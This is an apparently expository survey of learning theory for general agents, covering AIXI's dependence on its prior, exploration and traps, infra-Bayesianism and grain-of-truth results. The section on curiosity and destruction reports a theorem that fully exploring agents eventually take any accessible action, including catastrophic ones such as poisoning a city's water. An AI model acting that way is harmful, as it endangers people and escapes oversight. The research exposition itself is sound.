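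*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) studies learners that see only the reward of the action they chose. It proves that if the way rewards depend on contexts and actions never changes, there is always an optimistically universal rule, meaning one that succeeds on every source where any rule can. With finitely many actions, this rule works for the same sources as online learning with full feedback, so the limited feedback does surprisingly little harm. The rule treats contexts that recur often individually and looks for a policy that suits the others as a group. With a continuous range of actions and no restriction on the rewards, no learner succeeds on any source, because actions that are close together need not have similar results.

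*Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023), by the same three authors, shows that no optimistically universal rule exists in general if rewards can change over time. For example, one product may sell fairly well to everybody, while a few customers love a second product and most reject it. A rule that has to do well when customers can only be judged as a group must test the second product less and less, so it misses the returning customers who would have bought it every time. When rewards can also react to the learner's past actions, success requires knowing in advance how fast repeated contexts may build up.

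A learner guaranteed low regret can still do badly when other people react to its choices. Suppose two partners each choose every day whether to cooperate. If both do, each earns 3, and if neither does, each earns 1. A partner who cheats on a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. A learner cheats on the first day, and its partner never cooperates again. If the learner keeps cheating, it earns 1,004 over 1,000 days. Its regret is zero, because no fixed policy would have earned more against the moves the partner actually made. If it had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 3,000.

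## AIXI: a universal agent and the problem of exploration

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that plans its actions with the same kind of universal mixture that Solomonoff's predictor uses. Unlike the low-regret learner that cheated its partner, AIXI considers how others would react to different moves when it plans. Its defenders treat it as the theoretical upper limit of intelligence. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior that would only delay a predictor can mislead AIXI forever.

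### Planning with a universal mixture

AIXI works in the standard reinforcement learning setting, where at each step an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

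Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value V(π, ν) of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected sum of discounted rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It gives every computable environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If ξ is the mixture of all these environments, then AIXI is

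the policy π with the highest V(π, ξ).

For every possible plan, AIXI calculates how much reward the plan would earn in each environment that fits the history so far, and averages the results using the current weights. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average, then repeats the calculation.

Legg and Hutter used the same average to define a measure of intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score of a policy is

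Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. A policy scores well if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, and the simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the score use the same universal machine. Legg and Hutter left out environments that are not computable because no computer could run such a test, and because most of them have little structure for an agent to learn.

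### What an agent never finds out

Solomonoff's predictor observes the next bit whatever it predicted, so it always gets evidence that helps correct its mistakes. An agent, like the online shop that recommends one product, observes only the results of the actions it takes.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while AIXI follows that policy. Its estimates for actions it never tries have no such guarantee, so AIXI could predict everything it sees almost perfectly and still miss a much better course of action.

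An agent explores when it tries unfamiliar actions and exploits when it uses the best ones it knows. Exploring usually means giving up some reward now, and it may bring more later. AIXI explores only if it expects to gain more reward than it gives up, and that expectation comes from its prior. A bad prior can therefore stop AIXI from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior.

### The dogmatic prior

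Leike and Hutter formalized this worry as a theorem. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and consider the policy "always press left". They define a punishing world that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent presses left. If the agent ever presses right, every later reward is 0. They build a new universal mixture that gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small number ε. The construction works for any computable policy, even a bad one.

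Let ε be 0.1, so that the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. These don't add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum. This gives the punishing world a share of 1/(1 + ε), or 0.909, and the ordinary mixture a share of ε/(1 + ε), or 0.091. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.2 from pressing left.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Share | Value of pressing left | Value of pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing world | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0 |
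| Ordinary mixture | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.2 | at most 0.091 |

The agent presses left. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities to whatever follows, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares at 0.909 and 0.091, even after a million presses. Only pressing the right button could separate the two hypotheses, and the agent expects to lose more than half of its future reward by pressing it. It will consider pressing right only if the value it expects from pressing left falls to 0.091 or below. Even if the right button gives a reward of 1 every time, the agent will not learn this if it keeps pressing left.

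Following Cromwell's rule would not have helped, because the ordinary mixture contains every computable environment and so the true one already had a positive prior. This prior is also almost harmless for a predictor, since giving the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05 adds at most 4.3 bits to the predictor's total log loss, however long it runs. But the same change can deprive an agent of most of its possible reward at every step.

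A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at very easy tasks. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, the prior can keep it on a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because it ignores later punishment.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. Every program on the chosen machine starts with a string of bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the two buttons at that step. Since all the strings have equal weight, the two buttons always look equally good. Every policy then counts as optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

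### Stupid AIXIs and intelligent idlers

AIXI's Legg–Hutter score on an ordinary machine can be as close as we like to the lowest possible score if we give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter call this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the machine that defines the score. Suppose the new machine puts nearly all the weight on a world that gives a reward of 1 forever unless the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, in which case it gives no reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. On yet another machine, a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

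Hutter had also proved that AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If one policy always presses left and a rival at some point presses right, there is a computable environment where both get the same results up to that point, after which pressing left earns 1 forever and pressing right earns 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

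Leike and Hutter accept that the machines behind these contrived priors should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the equations had no solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, which somebody would still have to choose. This test would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, but a dogmatic prior could pass. With ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is short if the fixed policy is simple.

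A sensible-looking prior can also make an agent stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent has a safe button that always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second button that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving one from the start, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later starts. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

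At the first step, a test is worthwhile because it has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe button. Now suppose the agent tests the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay has risen to 102/103, so another test is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46.

Here 0.45 is the value of missing one reward and then going back to the safe button. The agent therefore never tests the second button again. If that button starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on. The prior is ordinary, and the agent is right to stop testing, given what it believes.

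### Two doors

The strictest standard for an agent is low regret compared with following the best policy from the start. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a simple example to show that no agent can meet this standard for some classes of environments. Suppose the agent's first action is to open one of two doors. In one world, the left door leads to heaven, where every reward is as high as possible, and the right door leads to hell, where every reward is as low as possible. In the other world, the doors are swapped.

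An agent that opens the left door with probability p loses, on average, 1 − p of the achievable value in the first world and p in the second, so it must lose at least half in one of them. More computing power would not help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses. The class of all computable environments contains both worlds, so no agent can have low regret throughout that class.

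The wrong door is a trap, an action with irreversible bad consequences that the agent can't safely learn about by trying it. A predictor never faces traps because its guesses don't change the sequence. Real agents do face them, and death is the most obvious example. According to the same post, how to act when there may be traps is a big open problem in learning theory.

Experience with similar doors helps only if similar doors lead to similar results. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note only by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says yes. But the man has decided that in the thirteenth round he will shoot anyone who says yes, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, because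 intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows.

Some smaller classes of environments are learnable. One is slot machines whose odds never depend on earlier plays. Another is worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't observe the state directly. In these worlds, a short series of mistakes does little harm in the long run.

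### Agents that keep exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard. It requires that, in every environment in a given class, an agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard immediately, because no policy could do better there.

AIXI fails even this standard. Laurent Orseau proved in papers from 2010 and 2013 that it is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. The two-button agent illustrates why, because an agent that stops testing will miss any later improvement.

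Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that explores more. Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and works as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment, for long enough to cover most of the discounted future.
3. Update the weights on what happened and draw again.

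In the two-button problem, after a failed test at step 100, the worlds in which the second button starts giving reward later still have 1/103 of the weight. Eventually the agent draws one of these worlds and presses the second button again. If that test fails too, these worlds lose weight and the tests become rarer, but they never stop.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, but they couldn't say how fast. They also proved that the agent's average regret per step shrinks to zero if the environment always lets it recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions. In an environment with traps, a single mistake can reduce the agent's reward by a fixed amount at every later step.

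The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99. Of 1,000 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of them on average before it finds that machine. By Leike and colleagues' formula, it earns about 500 units less than the maximum possible reward over the first 1,000 rounds, while an agent that stays with the safe machine earns 10 less.

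An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best possible with probability 1. Researchers had already proved that an agent must sometimes act at random to meet this standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that explores at random moments, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the standard in all computable environments, as long as it looks only a limited distance ahead. The paper leaves open whether a more far-sighted agent could do the same.

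### Curiosity and destruction

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this warning for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They assume that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, every event one can define either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

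The paper's title refers to the agent's destruction. An event becomes inaccessible once the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. People can normally harm themselves with everyday objects, and someone who can't has lost many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues therefore call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated".

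The proof begins by supposing that the agent presses a red button five times, gets nothing good, and never presses it again. A second world is identical except that a sixth press leads to maximal reward forever. This world is computable, and the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes it from the real one, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it misses out on maximal reward at every step, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh and an eighth. The argument applies to any computable sequence of actions in any situation that keeps coming up.

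These sequences include the ones that can destroy the agent. If each attempt has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying it, the probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This probability approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The No Heaven Assumption matters because an agent that already gets nearly the highest possible reward has nothing better to look for. But Cohen and colleagues report that all the asymptotically optimal agents then known, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything even without this assumption. A similar theorem holds for agents that need to be optimal only on average over time, though for them a dangerous event may remain accessible, at increasingly rare times.

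The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent could satisfy it and still last for billions of years. "Incapacitated" also covers some outcomes that don't sound bad, such as an agent that has protected itself so well that nothing it does could destroy it. But the theorem applies to every event, so anyone relying on such an agent would have to worry about more than the agent's survival. For example, if it keeps having a real chance to poison a city's water, it will eventually do so.

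The trouble comes from requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he didn't jump because he thought it very unlikely to work. An agent that reasons this way gives up asymptotic optimality and accepts that, given its prior, it will never answer some questions. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring.

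### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from watching, it lets the mentor choose the actions for a while. Otherwise, it does what looks best under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help falls to zero.

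They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, Inq, another exploring agent called BayesExp, and the mentor itself. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of the steps, while the other agents explored until they fell into traps.

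The experiment is small, and Mentee is not completely safe, because it may still walk into a trap if it wrongly believes that something is good. The result also depends on a mentor who already knows which actions to avoid. This knowledge is another starting assumption, drawn from someone else's experience. Humans rely heavily on such knowledge too. Parents let children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, and people can learn from others that death caps are poisonous.

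A superintelligence with human mentors could avoid the traps that people know about this way. But for actions that no person has ever taken, such as releasing a new kind of organism, it would have to rely on its own model of the world, and therefore partly on its prior.

### AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the Legg–Hutter score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. It defines human-level AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the far end of the continuum, and real systems can only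 approach it.

They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments under the universal prior, though some agents may earn more in particular environments. They also say AIXI should be compared with a learning algorithm, not a trained model, unless AIXI has seen the same training data. A specialised system could beat it on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually win as the tests became broader.

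All of this is correct if the tests are weighted by AIXI's own prior. But even though AIXI has the highest possible average, another agent can do better in a particular world. If heaven is behind the right-hand door and AIXI's prior favours the left, a machine that can only open right-hand doors does better.

The paper also says that AIXI solves the problem of exploration implicitly, because it explores whenever it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough. This describes how AIXI behaves, but an agent can be certain enough to stop exploring and still be wrong. The agent with the dogmatic prior also explores only when its beliefs make exploring seem worthwhile, and because they never do, it doesn't explore at all.

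Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings of AIXI, the first being that no computer can run it. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved that AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor, which a computer can approach in the limit. When two actions have almost the same value, increasingly accurate estimates may never settle which is better. A computer can approach a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's, but it can never confirm that it has reached one.

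AIXI is not in its own class of hypotheses, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. Another criticism is that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

The last shortcoming is the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues write that people often consider it irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. That is fair for prediction but understates the problem for agents, because Hutter, who co-wrote that paper, also showed with Leike that a bad choice can do permanent damage.

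Physical limits would also slow a superintelligence's exploration. According to the paper, some experiments must run in real time because nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to make the experiments unnecessary. An agent that thinks a million times faster than a person may still have to wait ten years for the result of a ten-year trial.

### Agents that handle many goals

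An agent that handles a wide enough range of goals cannot avoid these difficulties by acting well without learning how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have an internal model of its world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that intelligent behaviour could arise without one, because the world is its own best model.

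The setting is a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, so the world contains no traps. Each of its goals is a series of subgoals, such as fetching a tool, then repairing a machine, then finding an engineer. Let n be the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

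Now let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch the agent's choices can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a gate. We could let the agent choose between making the gate open at most 60 times in 100 pulls and making it open more than 60 times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we repeat the question with other numbers, we can estimate how often the gate opens from the point where the agent's choice changes.

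For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its world, whatever its design. This conclusion doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

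An experiment tested agents in a random world with 20 states and five possible actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. The models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem proves only that an agent's policy contains the information in such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. It still means that a general agent can't get around the limits on learning. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can be reliable at long tasks only in areas where it is feasible to learn how things work. Elsewhere it has to learn as it goes, only as fast as the world responds.

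The model may also leave out rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound for the agent with 101 subgoals is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore perform well on all of these goals without knowing that the event can happen. It could find out later with little harm if the world has no traps, but otherwise the event might destroy it.

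## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

Many guarantees for learners assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the true environment completely. No agent that acts in the physical world can rely on this assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may describe only part of the world. An alternative approach enlarges the hypothesis class until it contains the agent itself.

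### Why the true hypothesis is missing

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the practical reason why none of an agent's hypotheses may be exactly true. An exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and predicting what happens next would take far more computing power than the agent has. A household robot can predict how a plate falls, but it can't hold a complete description of the people who live in the house.

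A bigger computer would not help, because the computer is also part of the world. A program can contain a copy of its own code, but it can't in general predict its next decision before making it, because it could then do the opposite of what it predicted, as in Putnam's diagonal argument.

Agents of equal power cause the same difficulty for each other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe what happens if we add the missing hypotheses one at a time. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use, and each works out the best response to that list. If Ann's best response isn't on Bob's list, we can add it. But this changes Bob's beliefs, so his best response may change to one that isn't on Ann's list. Adding that one changes Ann's best response, and so on.

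### Confident and wrong

Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses about a string of bits, a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.7 and a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.2. It starts with a weight of one half on each. The bits actually alternate, starting with 0. Each pair 01 has a likelihood of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the second, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 1.31. After forty bits, the learner is 99.6% sure of the first coin.

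Both hypotheses are false, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so the one that fits the data less badly ends up with nearly all the weight. The learner would now pay almost 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the next bit is 1. Anyone who notices that the bits alternate can sell it a ticket before every 0, and it will keep losing money without correcting its prediction.

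Low regret under every hypothesis in a class doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour outside the class either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent chooses between a good action and a bad one whose loss is 1 higher. All its hypotheses are slot machines whose results are independent from one play to the next. The agent takes the bad action until the results first fail to alternate, then takes the good action forever. If the results are independent, the alternation soon breaks, and the agent takes the bad action fewer than three times on average. But if the results always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

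The example is contrived, as the post says, but a guarantee of low regret can't rule out such a policy. If alternation is added to the class, the same problem arises with another pattern that the class lacks. The post uses one with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9.

A predictor with a very broad class of hypotheses can sometimes predict well even when none of them is true. The post cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that if every second bit in a sequence is the same, Solomonoff's predictor eventually predicts those bits almost perfectly, even if no program could produce the bits in between. They left open whether it also learns the right probabilities when the repeated bits are slightly random.

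### Hypotheses that leave things open

In infra-Bayesianism, "every second bit is 0, and the others can be anything" can be a single hypothesis. A hypothesis gives, for each action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The theory gives no probabilities to the members of the set. Researchers call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.

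The agent values each policy by its worst case,

value of π = the minimum, over all distributions μ in the set, of the expected reward of π under μ,

and picks the policy with the highest value. Writers on the theory imagine an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows.

Suppose a driver always earns 5 by taking the valley road, but by taking the mountain road earns 10 if the pass is open and nothing if it is blocked. The driver knows only that the chance of an open pass is between 0.4 and 0.9.

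| Road | Pass open | Pass blocked | Average, if all chances from 0.4 to 0.9 are equally likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mountain | 10 | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |

A Bayesian with this uniform prior takes the mountain road, and an infra-Bayesian takes the valley road. If the chance never changed, the driver could learn it by trying the mountain road. But the hypothesis allows the chance to change every day, perhaps in response to the driver's earlier choices, so good trips on the mountain road in the past don't guarantee a good one tomorrow.

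Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applies the same rule to two urns of red and black balls. A ball from the first urn is equally likely to be red or black, so a bet that pays 100 for red is worth 50. For the second urn, the chance of red could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a bet that pays 100 for either color is worth only 30. No single probability of red gives both the red bet and the black bet a value of 30, because the chances of red and black must add up to 1.

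### What the regret bounds guarantee

An infra-Bayesian learner starts with a class of these partial hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. More than one can be true. If the pass is always open with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, a hypothesis with that range is true, and so is the one with the wider range. Under the narrower hypothesis, the mountain road guarantees 6 on average.

The learner's regret against a true hypothesis over T rounds is

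T × (the best reward per round that the hypothesis guarantees) − the learner's expected total reward.

The narrower hypothesis is true here, so a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class must earn about 6 a day. Kosoy proved that for a family of problems with a linear structure, a learner's regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

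Her example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. On average, a fixed number of residents go out, but they choose unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. Neither of the standard theories of bandits applies, because one requires conditions that don't vary from day to day and the other requires rewards that change smoothly with the settings.

Appel and Kosoy extend the results to tasks with several steps. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove a regret bound of about

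H × √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. The previous bound grew like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. Their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, and they leave open whether a fast one can also achieve regret of order √T.

The drawback, as Kosoy says, is a weaker notion of regret. The learner only has to match the reward it could have guaranteed in advance, which may be much less than the best fixed action would have earned. As before, the guarantee also depends on the hypothesis class. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but a learner with no other true hypothesis is guaranteed almost nothing. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still assumes that some hypothesis is true and useful, though that hypothesis no longer has to be complete.

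### The hot stove

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* accepts the theorems but calls the guarantees "pretty weak". The policy that takes the bad action while the results alternate still has low regret. Suppose the agent loses 10 for every 1 that comes up and loses another 1 for each bad action. If Murphy alternates the results perfectly, the agent loses 5 + 1 = 6 per step on average. But a slot-machine hypothesis that lets Murphy keep alternating also lets him produce a 1 every time, and then the agent loses 10 per step. Taking the bad action during alternation doesn't make the worst case any worse, so it adds almost no regret.

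A more detailed hypothesis can expose a flaw. In the pattern based on square numbers, about 61% of the bits are 1s. The hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the others can be anything" allows up to 67%. Under this hypothesis, an agent whose flaw is to take the bad action during the pattern loses 6.67 per step if Murphy produces as many 1s as possible, but 7.08 if Murphy produces the pattern. The flaw makes the worst case worse, so a learner with low regret under this hypothesis can't have it. The post's author considers this the theory's main hope, but doubts that anyone can say which hypotheses a realistic agent would need.

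The author also describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent expects everything else to go as badly as its hypotheses allow. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why Murphy would permit so much good luck, so no guarantee covers what it does next, and it might touch the stove.

A defender of the theory replied in the comments that every agent has to explore, and that early chemists also looked foolish to others. The defender thought a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The author answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that it was strange for the weather to cancel what it had learned. The defender then proposed a stricter requirement to exclude this behaviour, but withdrew it because two hypotheses can both be true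 even when no policy is optimal for both. Traps also remain a problem, since the two doors to heaven and hell defeat an infra-Bayesian learner too.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, tested on very small problems. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. However, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine,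 as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. A player takes either a closed box alone or the closed box plus an open one that contains $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

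In the third problem, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying machine is a trap, because the player also sometimes loses 1,000 on it (the reported results imply a chance of about 1% per play). The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds. The results below compare it with a Bayesian that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

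| Agent | Worlds that were risky | Agent's prior for "risky" | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| Bayesian | 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| Bayesian | 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| Bayesian | 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret of 39.6 means it played the worse machine about 99 times in 100. A Bayesian with a less extreme prior would also have been careful. After learning which machine paid more often, it would have avoided that machine if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%.

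None of these experiments tests the situation that motivated the theory, in which no hypothesis is true. In the trap problem, both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent failed because it gave that world too little weight. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

### Agents that belong to their own hypothesis class

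The other approach is to find a class that contains the agents that reason about it. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the other players' actual strategies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if all players in an endlessly repeated game have such beliefs and respond to them optimally, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

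Such classes are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of two partners who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose the class consists of every strategy of the form "cooperate until step t or until the partner cheats, then cheat forever". The best response to any prior over this class is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move.

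Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program print a 1 with a probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. For example, a program could ask whether it will itself print a 1 with a probability above one half, then print a 1 if the answer is no and a 0 if the answer is yes. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, so it answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

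Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian agents that reason about the class. No computer can run the oracle, but a computer can approach its answers in the limit.

A grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee an equilibrium if the players don't know what game they are in. In the heads-or-tails game, suppose the player who wins when the choices match repeats heads, heads, tails. The other player always plays heads, so it loses two rounds in three. Dogmatic priors can keep both on these strategies forever, since each expects disaster if it changes. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium, because they keep exploring.

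In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, and they supply one. They also explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. One of these theorems assumes that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action that the random one might well take. The new class doesn't meet this assumption, because it contains random strategies for which no deterministic strategy in the class does this.

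Meulemans and colleagues go further and have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. This changes what the agent can do when its partner is a copy of itself. In standard game theory, the agent should cheat because it does better that way whatever its partner does, even though both would do better by cooperating. An agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour can treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, and cooperate.

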